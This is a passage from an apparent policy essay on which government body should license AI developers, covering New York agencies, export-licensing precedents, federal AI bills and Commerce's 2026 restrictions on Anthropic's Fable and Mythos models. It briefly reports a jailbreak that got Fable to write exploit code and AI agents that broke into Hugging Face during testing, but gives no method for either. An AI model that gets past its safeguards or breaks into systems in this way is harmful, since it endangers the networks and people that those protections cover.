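| Technology office | Fair: knows computer systems and security, but not model testing | Weak: serves state agencies and doesn't license businesses | Weak: no comparable record of punishing companies | Fair: a regular budget, but for running the state's own systems | Weak: might have to license software that it buys |
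| Attorney general | Fair: a new AI unit whose technical skill is unproven | Fair: handles some registrations, but mainly goes to court | Strong: can demand documents and sue | Fair: depends mostly on the state budget | Good: elected separately from the governor, but would both license and prosecute |
| New agency | Unknown: could hire specialists but starts with none | Weak at first: must build everything | Depends on the statute | Good if the law lets it charge companies | Potentially the best, if the law protects its members and limits its mission |

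The technology office is the least suitable. Government Technology's *New York Digital Government Summit 2026* (2026) describes the work of the office's director as improving the state's digital services and defending them against cyberattacks. Under the licensing bill, software that helps any government agency make decisions counts as high-risk. The office might therefore have to decide whether to license a program it had recommended to a state agency. Its role should be limited to advising the licensing agency on security.

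The attorney general's office has a better claim to issue the licence. In November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will enforce state AI laws, investigate possible harms and help develop policy, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Her office also has experience of approvals, because property developers must submit their offering plans to it before they sell new condominiums. But companies might hide problems from a licensing official whose colleagues could sue them over the same facts. It seems better to keep the attorney general as the prosecutor, as both the RAISE Act and the licensing bill do.

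A new agency could be the best choice in the long run but a poor one for the first few years. New York legalised recreational cannabis in March 2021 and set up a new agency to license it, but the first legal shop didn't open until the end of December 2022. Delaying a shop's opening by 21 months does little harm, but if hospitals were already using Larkfield's program, a similar delay would force the state to either let it run unlicensed or take it away from patients.

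That leaves DFS as the strongest existing candidate for frontier developers. Its examiners already inspect companies that are reluctant to disclose their affairs, and since 2017 its cybersecurity rules have required banks and insurers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. It has also told those companies that the launch of a powerful new AI model may be a reason to update their cyber-risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) identifies another advantage, which is that states could securely share confidential AI safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators.

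The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS) has had trouble with delays. Some years ago it told the legislature that each of its divisions had extensive backlogs. It had begun to track every filing more than 60 days old, and cleared over 11,000 banking and insurance filings in a year. This suggests that DFS can fall behind but can also catch up, and a statutory deadline would help. A banking crisis could also draw the superintendent's attention away from AI, so DIGIT should have its own budget and a director with a fixed term. The legislature could later make DIGIT a separate agency without starting again.

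DFS is a less obvious choice for Larkfield, because experience in examining banks doesn't help in judging why a system missed a tumour. The Department of Health should review the evidence on medical systems, and DFS's financial examiners should review the evidence on credit scoring. DIGIT could still receive the applications and issue the licences, so that a company with several products wouldn't have to work out which office to approach. If DIGIT wanted to license a scan reader against the Department of Health's advice, it should have to publish its reasons before any hospital used the program.

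## Whether a foreign ministry should issue the licence

The case for involving a foreign ministry is stronger with a frontier developer than with a company like Larkfield. If Larkfield sold its scan reader to a hospital in Toronto, nobody would expect American diplomats to check whether it could find a tumour. But people in a hundred countries may use a frontier developer's model, and a thief could sell the weights in any of them. A supporter of licensing by a foreign ministry could argue that advanced AI crosses borders, affects allies and rivals, and may require treaties to control, so the ministry that already deals with these matters should decide who may operate it.

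### Borders, allies and treaties

Countries leave medicines, aircraft and bank payments to health, aviation and financial regulators, even though all three cross borders, as AI does when a person in Berlin uses a model that runs in Virginia. Those regulators make agreements with their foreign counterparts so that, for example, one country can rely on another's tests of an aircraft. Borders matter most in deciding who may receive a model, and export licences cover that decision. An operator's licence depends mainly on whether the company can control its model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would have been just as alarming if every computer involved had been in one country.

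Even for exports, a trade department has a good claim to issue the licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security already licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses, including advanced chips.

The effect on allies and rivals is a better reason to involve diplomats. An ally's banks may need early warning of a model that can find flaws in their software, and a rival government might see the same model as a weapon. An engineer at a technology regulator would probably know little about either concern. But a foreign ministry might also use licences to bargain with other governments. It might approve a weak application because an ally wanted the product, or delay a sound one during a tariff dispute. Arms export licensing is partly meant to work this way, because governments use arms sales to reward friends. In licensing AI operators, it would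 create a conflict of interest between diplomacy and regulation, much like the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

A treaty wouldn't require the ministry that negotiated it to license companies. The State Department is the official American contact for the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the Commerce Department collects the declarations that private chemical plants must file and accompanies international inspectors on visits to those plants. Under an AI treaty, the State Department could similarly negotiate limits on training, for example, and a technical regulator could check whether companies respected them.

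### How the US State Department licenses arms

The State Department does run one large licensing system, for arms exports, under the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. Suppose another Buffalo company makes infrared sights for tanks. It must register with the department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls and pay at least $3,000 a year, even if it sells only to the US Army. It must name its owners and senior officers and disclose certain criminal charges against them. If its owners or senior officers change, it has five days to tell the directorate, and it must give sixty days' notice before selling itself to a foreign buyer.

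After registering, the company still needs a licence to export. To sell the sights to the Polish army, it submits an application describing the goods, their value, the final user and any intermediaries. The directorate can decide simple cases itself, but it sends harder ones to the Defense Department, which assesses the technology, and to State's own regional and human-rights offices. A presidential directive of 2008 set a general limit of sixty days, with exceptions. Congress must also get advance notice of large sales, usually fifteen days for NATO members and a few other close allies and thirty days for everyone else. It can pass a resolution to block a sale, though the President can veto the resolution.

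The licence usually lasts up to four years. Under a programme called Blue Lantern, embassy staff investigate some buyers before the directorate grants a licence and some deliveries afterwards. They might visit a depot near Warsaw to see whether the sights are there. The directorate receives more than 20,000 applications a year, but embassies carry out only a few hundred checks, which officials choose by risk. Nobody in the programme checks whether the Buffalo factory is safe or whether the sights work.

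The arms-export system would suit an AI company badly. It requires a licence for each sale, which makes sense when the buyers are armies, but a chatbot may gain thousands of foreign users in an hour. Under the arms rules, showing controlled technical data to a foreign engineer counts as an export even inside the United States, unless the engineer is a permanent resident or has similar status. A frontier developer might therefore need permission before some of its own researchers could read the training code. Federal law also bars courts from reviewing a decision to put an item on the munitions list, the State Department's list of controlled arms, which would be a problem for a licence that may restrict speech.

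A foreign ministry's main advantage is its embassies. If a frontier developer rented a data centre in the Gulf, the State Department would have staff in the country who could visit it and ask the local government about the owner. A domestic regulator would have to borrow those staff.

### Encryption moves to Commerce

Export licensing for two kinds of product has moved between departments, which gives some evidence of how much the choice of department matters. The first was encryption. In the early 1990s the State Department treated most encryption software as a munition but readily approved exports of weak versions. Netscape therefore offered two editions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for nearly everyone else.

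A key is a secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker must try. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one of Netscape's 40-bit keys in eight days. At the same speed, a 56-bit key would have taken 65,536 times as long, or about 1,400 years. A small change in the rule therefore made a large difference to foreign customers.

President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in November 1996. Commerce began to allow exports with 56-bit keys, but at first only for companies that promised to develop a way for the government to recover their customers' keys. The Justice Department gained a say in licensing decisions. Clinton's order also stopped Commerce from lifting controls merely because foreign companies sold comparable products. Commerce loosened the controls much further in January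 2000, when it let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a single technical review.

Nobody measured the cost to industry well. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, forecast that the controls would cost the American economy between about $35 billion and $96 billion over five years, a range so wide that the forecast was closer to a guess. A 1999 survey from George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign buyers could get encryption elsewhere.

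The effect on security is just as hard to measure. American intelligence agencies presumably read more messages while foreigners used weak keys, but the records are secret. The weak versions also outlasted the rules that produced them. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could make many websites use export-grade encryption, which by then anyone could break in hours with rented computers.

The President's policy seems to have mattered more in loosening the rules than which department carried it out. The main relaxation came more than three years after the transfer to Commerce. By then foreign competition had grown, the industry had lobbied hard, many members of Congress supported a bill to loosen the controls, and the courts had sided with Daniel Bernstein. Commerce probably did find it easier to treat a browser as a consumer product, because it already regulated consumer products.

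### Satellites move twice

Licensing of commercial communications satellites moved from the State Department to Commerce and back again. Clinton transferred the last of them to Commerce in 1996. Congress then learned that two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had helped to investigate failed launches of Chinese rockets carrying their satellites, without the licences State considered necessary. This help was a concern because a rocket that launches satellites reliably has much in common with a long-range missile. Congress returned commercial satellites and their parts to State's munitions list from March 1999, and took away the President's power to remove them. Loral paid $20 million to settle the government's case in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million in 2003.

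The State Department's rules reached further than Commerce's. Commerce generally ignored American parts that made up only a small share of a foreign product's value, but under State's rules, the maker of a French satellite with even one American part from the munitions list needed American permission to export it. Thales Alenia Space, a European manufacturer, responded by designing satellites without controlled American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free", after the initials of State's arms regulations.

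According to the industry's trade association, American manufacturers' share of world satellite revenue fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to roughly 40% in the mid-2000s. In a Commerce Department survey published in 2014, space companies blamed the State Department's rules for about $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012, though these companies wanted looser rules.

The manufacturers largely blamed the 1999 transfer for their decline. But the market collapsed at about the same time, after Iridium and other satellite-phone ventures went bankrupt, and European manufacturers merged into stronger competitors. The number of orders is also small. If customers order twenty large satellites in a year, losing four of those orders lowers a country's share by twenty percentage points. The "ITAR-free" satellites are better evidence that the transfer hurt sales, because a rival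 designed and advertised them specifically to avoid the American rules. American companies probably did lose sales because of the transfer, but nobody can say how much of their decline it caused.

The benefit to security is uncertain too. China kept launching satellites and learned to build better ones. Some supposedly ITAR-free satellites contained controlled American parts, and in 2013 the parts' supplier, Aeroflex, agreed to pay $8 million. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could return to Commerce without harming national security. A law signed in January 2013 restored the President's power to move them, and most moved in 2014. The ban on exporting them to China stayed in place, which suggests Congress could have kept that ban in 1999 and spared customers in France and Canada most of the trouble.

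A rule that followed American parts into foreign products would be still harder to apply to AI. A German company might build its hospital software on an American model and then need the US government's consent to sell it in Austria. It could avoid the problem by switching suppliers. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) points out that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models. Keeping the power at Commerce wouldn't guarantee light treatment either, because Commerce used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026.

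### Private satellites that photograph the Earth

An arms licence usually permits a particular sale or agreement, whereas Larkfield or a frontier developer needs permission for a continuing activity. The closest precedent for a foreign ministry granting such permission is in Canada. Since 2007, companies have needed a licence from the Minister of Foreign Affairs to operate an Earth-observation satellite from Canada. American companies get theirs from the Commerce Department.

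| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Minister of Foreign Affairs | Secretary of Commerce |
| Other departments | The minister consults Defence and others | Defense determines the conditions needed for national security, and State those needed for international obligations |
| Time limit | 180 days for a new licence | 120 days by statute; the 2020 rules aim for 60 |
| Main conditions | The operator must keep control of the satellite, limit who receives raw data, and plan for the satellite's disposal | Conditions depend largely on whether customers can already buy similar images elsewhere |
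| Emergencies | The foreign or defence minister can order an interruption | Commerce can limit operations when Defense or State asks |
| Inspection | Inspectors can enter the operator's premises | Officials can inspect the operator, which also certifies its compliance every year |
| Official review | An independent review every five years | No fixed schedule; a presidential directive of 2018 led to the 2020 rules |

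Canada had a diplomatic reason for its choice. It was preparing to launch Radarsat-2, a privately owned radar satellite that can take pictures through cloud and at night, and in 2000 it signed an agreement with the United States on how each country would control such systems. The satellite is also an example of how the State Department's arms rules can burden an ally. After trouble over American export permission, its Canadian owner replaced the American company that was to build the satellite's main body with an Italian one.

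The foreign minister's licence has worked less smoothly for ordinary businesses. A Norwegian company built satellite dishes at Inuvik in the Canadian Arctic, then waited about two years for the licences it needed to use them. A space-law institute at McGill University carried out the official review in 2017 and recommended that Canada adopt a broader space law. The existing law was designed for a few sensitive satellites, but by then the foreign ministry also had to apply it to universities and start-ups with shoebox-sized satellites.

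Commerce has had delays too. Before 2020, American companies complained of long waits for licences for new kinds of sensor, often because the Defense Department or an intelligence agency had concerns. The 2020 rules put systems into three tiers, depending on who else sells similar images. If a foreign company already does, the American operator gets only basic conditions. If only other American companies do, officials can add some restrictions. If nobody else does, the system may get further temporary restrictions. In 2023, Commerce removed 39 of these temporary restrictions from existing licences.

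Commerce's system improved when it adopted clearer rules, many years after the department took over licensing. The department's knowledge of the market probably helped, because the tiers depend on what foreign competitors sell. A domestic licence can also carry conditions set purely for foreign policy reasons. A 1996 law forbids Commerce to license images of Israel more detailed than those available from foreign companies, and Commerce has applied it without diplomats issuing the licence.

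The tiers would only partly help an AI regulator. If anyone can download a foreign model that writes dangerous computer viruses, keeping an equally capable American one off the market achieves little. But a foreign scan reader that misses tumours doesn't make Larkfield's any safer. Foreign availability is therefore a reason to relax controls on misuse, but not the usual tests for accident risk.

Satellites and AI models also pose different dangers. Most of the harm a satellite can do depends on what it photographs and who gets the pictures, which diplomats and soldiers understand well. An AI model may injure people because it doesn't work as its developer intended.

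### The agencies in federal AI bills

None of the main federal proposals since 2023 would have the State Department decide which AI systems may operate. In 2023, Altman wanted a new agency, and Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wanted an independent oversight body. The U.S. Senate's 2024 bill, *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence*, would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. By 2025 Blumenthal and Hawley had settled on the Department of Energy. Their new bill would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to a testing programme there before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Energy was a reasonable choice for testing because its national laboratories have supercomputers and scientists cleared to work on nuclear weapons.

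Even the House Foreign Affairs Committee preferred Commerce for exports, voting 43 to 3 in 2024 for the ENFORCE Act, which would have given Commerce's export bureau wider authority over AI systems. The bill's sponsor, Michael McCaul, said the bureau could already block exports of advanced chips but lacked clear authority over AI systems, according to WTTL's *AI Export Controls Act Clears House Committee*. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions*, would also have the head of that bureau require licences to export certain chips.

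#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, register large developers, receive incident reports and license independent verification organisations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). Frontier developers wouldn't need a licence themselves. But any that had earned over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the previous three years would have to hire a licensed verifier, which could see the developer's unredacted records at any time.

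The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets stricter licence terms for verifiers than New York's bill proposes for AI companies. Applicants must submit their test methods and prove their independence from the AI industry. The under secretary must revoke the licence if a verifier loses that independence or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. The under secretary may raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it, which is odd because better training methods are already letting developers build capable models with fewer operations.

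The Secretary of Commerce could also issue an emergency order to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order could apply to particular categories of people, so Commerce could apparently cut off all foreign users. The bill requires the Secretary to consult the under secretary, but that provision does not mention the State Department. The bill would also make this order the only federal power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, so the State Department could not issue a separate order for the same reason.

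The sponsors probably chose Commerce for practical reasons. Their earlier draft would have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce office that evaluates AI models (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*). Committee jurisdiction may also have mattered. The whole draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so the sponsors split it into eleven bills, each for the committee that covers its subject (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A large role for the State Department would have given the Foreign Affairs Committee a claim to the bill too.

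But Commerce doesn't yet have the office the bill describes. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, published on LessWrong, the bill creates the office only in one line of its definitions, yet requires it to produce all its main regulations within 180 days. If Congress gave the office no money or staff, the verifiers would in practice decide most technical questions.

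ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* leaves the choice of agency open but proposes that the government provide independent checks at first, because a market of private verifiers doesn't yet exist. Starting with government checks seems safer, because a young agency with some testing experience would more easily notice when a private verifier had done poor work.

#### Homeland Security and the NSA

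Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a way to slow or stop AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. The department would act through the head of its cybersecurity agency, CISA, which helps power companies and hospitals defend themselves against hackers. CISA would know a good deal about what might fail if a widely used model suddenly stopped.

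The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes its rules. For a shutdown order, the Act lists the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence as the officials to consult, but not the Secretary of State. If hospitals in Canada and Japan relied on the model being shut down, their governments might hear of the order from the company.

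The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. It might therefore not cover a repeat of the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before January, when he joins the House Democratic leadership, but in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee.

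The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would come much closer to product approval. It would give the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, access to covered models before release. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer wants a government review because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace one.

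The NSA probably has some of the best people in government for judging whether a model can break into computers. But the NSA is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, and ControlAI advises against putting the regulator in that department or among the intelligence agencies, partly because rules protecting Americans from intelligence gathering would make it hard for either to deal with American companies. Gottheimer and Lawler partly avoid this problem by having Commerce write the regulations, and the NSA could also confine itself to testing models without collecting anything about their users.

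#### A separate agency

A bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would create a new regulator, which MeriTalk describes as a cabinet-level agency. Under the bill, as its sponsors summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced AI development would stop until the regulator was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The bill would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* from Sanders's office. It depends on foreign cooperation more than any of the other bills, since a ban in one country would achieve little if others carried on, but its sponsors still wanted a separate regulator. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists a similar proposal from Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed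 for an independent AI safety agency.

Verma, Salha and colleagues, in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, propose a US Agency for Artificial Intelligence that would certify systems for deployment but not regulate research. They argue that each existing agency sees only its own sector, and they want technical decisions protected from short-term politics, as they are at the Federal Reserve. A board of experts in fields such as computer science, medicine, law and national security would review the riskiest systems.

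Their design would provide little of that protection. A Secretary of AI would lead the agency, and board members would serve two to four years, compared with fourteen for a full term as a Federal Reserve governor. Both the Senate and the House would confirm board members, although the Constitution gives that role to the Senate. The tiers are also a problem, because Larkfield's scan reader would go before the board as a medical system, while a consumer chatbot that could help someone attack a hospital's computers would usually need little more than disclosures.

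ControlAI models its proposed regulator on the Securities and Exchange Commission. Several commissioners would serve staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. That would make sudden political interference harder, though the President would still choose the chair. ControlAI accepts that Congress might instead leave the work in Commerce, move it to Energy or Homeland Security, or set up a coordinating committee of departments. It doesn't suggest the State Department.

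| Proposal | Who decides | Others with a formal role | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Commerce's own under secretary | Emergency orders last 45 days at first and 90 once final, and can be renewed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence | A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and officials have five days to answer |
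| American AI Security Act | Mainly the NSA, under Commerce's rules | The Defense Department and other designated officials | 30 days, with a possible 30 more; if officials miss the deadline, the company can release the model |
| US Agency for Artificial Intelligence | The agency and its review board | Independent auditors for some systems | No deadline proposed |
| ControlAI's regulator | An independent commission | A security board and scientific advisers | No deadline proposed |

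### Licensing by one agency, with advice from another

The State Department knows things that these agencies don't, and American law already uses that knowledge without making the department issue the licence. When Commerce licenses satellites, it must attach whatever conditions the Secretary of State considers necessary to meet international obligations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues nuclear export licences after the State Department sends it the administration's judgement on the sale.

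That second system faced a serious test in 1980. India wanted American uranium for its reactors at Tarapur, but it had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and refused to open all its nuclear plants to international inspection. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted unanimously against the export. President Carter, who wanted better relations with India, overruled the commission by executive order. The House voted to stop him, but the Senate let the sale go ahead by two votes. Whatever people thought of the result, they could see that the regulator had objected and that the President had taken responsibility for the decision. If the State Department had issued the licence itself, any disagreement might have stayed within the department.

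An AI law could follow this pattern. The regulator would decide whether a company was fit to operate and whether its model was safe, and would ask the State Department only these questions:

- Does an international agreement require a particular condition?
- Would a planned release or transfer to a foreign government seriously damage the security of an ally?
- Would a refusal or suspension cut off an essential service in another country?

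The State Department's answer on international agreements should bind the regulator, because the United States can't keep its promises if each agency interprets them for itself. Its other answers should be advice. If the regulator rejected that advice, both agencies would put their reasons in writing, and the President could overrule the regulator only by a public order. Officials might have to keep some details secret, but not the fact that the State Department had objected.

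Most applications would raise none of these questions. Larkfield could sell to the Toronto hospital without involving US diplomats, provided it met Canadian rules on medical devices. A frontier developer's applications would raise them more often, particularly if it offered an unreleased model to a foreign army or ran the only system that an ally's hospitals depended on.

The main danger is delay. Earth-observation companies waited longest when other departments objected and nobody forced a decision, so the State Department should have a deadline, perhaps fifteen days, after which the regulator could go ahead without it. For a frontier model, the fifteen days could start during training, when the developer first describes the model's likely abilities. In an emergency, the regulator would act at once and tell the State Department the same day, so that embassies could warn the governments affected.

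Consulting the State Department could also give it a veto in practice if the regulator's head owed the job to a President who always sided with the department. An independent commission would resist that pressure better than an under secretary of Commerce. The State Department would also need a few technical staff of its own, or it would object to models it didn't understand.

The coordinating committee that ControlAI mentions would give diplomats a stronger position. ControlAI's example is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, through which the Treasury, State, Defense and other departments jointly examine foreign purchases of American companies. That committee has 45 days for a first review and usually 45 more for an investigation. A company changing owners once may be able to wait that long, but a developer that finishes a new model every six weeks cannot. A committee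 also makes it hard for an applicant to learn which department objected and why.

New York could adopt little of this by itself, because the Constitution leaves foreign policy to the federal government. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because the law interfered with federal sanctions. If DIGIT refused a licence because a developer had sold its model to an unfriendly government, the developer would have a good chance of overturning the refusal in court. DIGIT could still refuse if the sale showed that the developer couldn't protect its weights, since a thief could use stolen weights against New Yorkers.

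## How US federal officials came to approve AI releases in 2026

The federal bills would give officials a new power to stop a dangerous model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used existing export laws to stop two models, and two weeks later OpenAI limited a launch at the administration's request. Congress had not passed any of the bills, and at the start of June President Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement.

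### The order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. White House officials then argued for weeks about how to respond. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an early draft of the executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing. Trump cancelled a planned signing in May because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

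The version he signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, is milder. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together.

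Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security pointed out that the administration couldn't lawfully have imposed one without a statute anyway. But the disclaimer limits only that section of the order. It doesn't take away powers that Congress has already given to departments, including Commerce's wide powers over exports.

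### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Its main requirement, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), was that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or giving any "foreign person" access to it. In the letter, Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

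The requirement covered foreign engineers in Anthropic's own American offices as well as customers in Berlin. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Larkfield had built its scan reader on Fable, the export rule would have left hospitals in Buffalo without it that evening.

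The letter followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports this account alongside Anthropic's claim that the technique revealed only a few minor, known flaws.

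Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon researchers had got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, and that all eight other models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write it too. If that is right, withdrawing Fable took little away from attackers. Officials could still reasonably have worried that someone who had got past the safeguards once would find a more dangerous way through.

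In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos without a licence to organisations on an attached list. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use it too. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, which makes sense if the danger depends mainly on who has access.

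The restrictions on Fable ended on 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to do in return:

- look for security risks and deal with them;
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
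- report malicious activity to the government.

Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. By Anthropic's account, researchers at Commerce's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment conflicts with what seems to have been Commerce's reason for acting, that the old safeguards were weak.

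### GPT-5.6 and the August framework

On the day that Mythos partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It had planned a public launch, but the administration asked it to start with a limited one. The Center for American Progress reports that the wider launch got what Axios called a green light on 8 July. No law seems to have required OpenAI to wait. But it had just seen a competitor lose its two best products, and the Center argues that this threat made the programme voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with very different politics, had already called the programme a de facto preapproval regime.

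The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and briefed the large AI companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. According to The Next Web, the tests and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unpublished in mid-October. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records and received 132 pages in September. Gary Marcus, who had testified beside Altman in 2023, wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that these records revealed the framework only "very partly".

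Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on the August meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every user and limits employees' access.

That last rule covers internal use, which the New York licensing bill leaves out, but apparently only during the 30-day review. Officials also asked for models as close to release as possible. They may therefore learn little about the months when a developer trains a model and starts using it for its own work.

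The framework leaves out open-weight models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found disagreement about whom this helps. Companies that publish their weights avoid the review, but customers may prefer a closed model that the government appears to have approved. The exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most, though few of their developers would probably have submitted them to a voluntary American review.

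By September the Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. The institute didn't get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report.

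### How one letter created a licence requirement

Commerce normally publishes a list of goods and technologies that need an export licence, so companies can look up their products. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public comment. Commerce had already used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will get the item. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The regulation fits the letter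 badly because it concerns particular countries, while the letter covered foreigners from every country. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the Act requires.

Treating remote access as an export was new. A customer in Berlin who uses a model remotely receives only its answers, while the model stays on a computer in Virginia. Commerce had said in opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members didn't think Commerce already had that power.

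The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers that Commerce might defend itself by arguing that a foreign laboratory could ask Fable huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might eventually give away the technology. The essay replies that the rule on foreigners inside the United States exempts compiled software, even though a skilled person can laboriously work out the source code from it. This answer is good but incomplete, because Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories extract capabilities from its models this way.

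Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought Commerce's authority was at least plausible. A particular answer, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. That argument justifies blocking dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on every foreign user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

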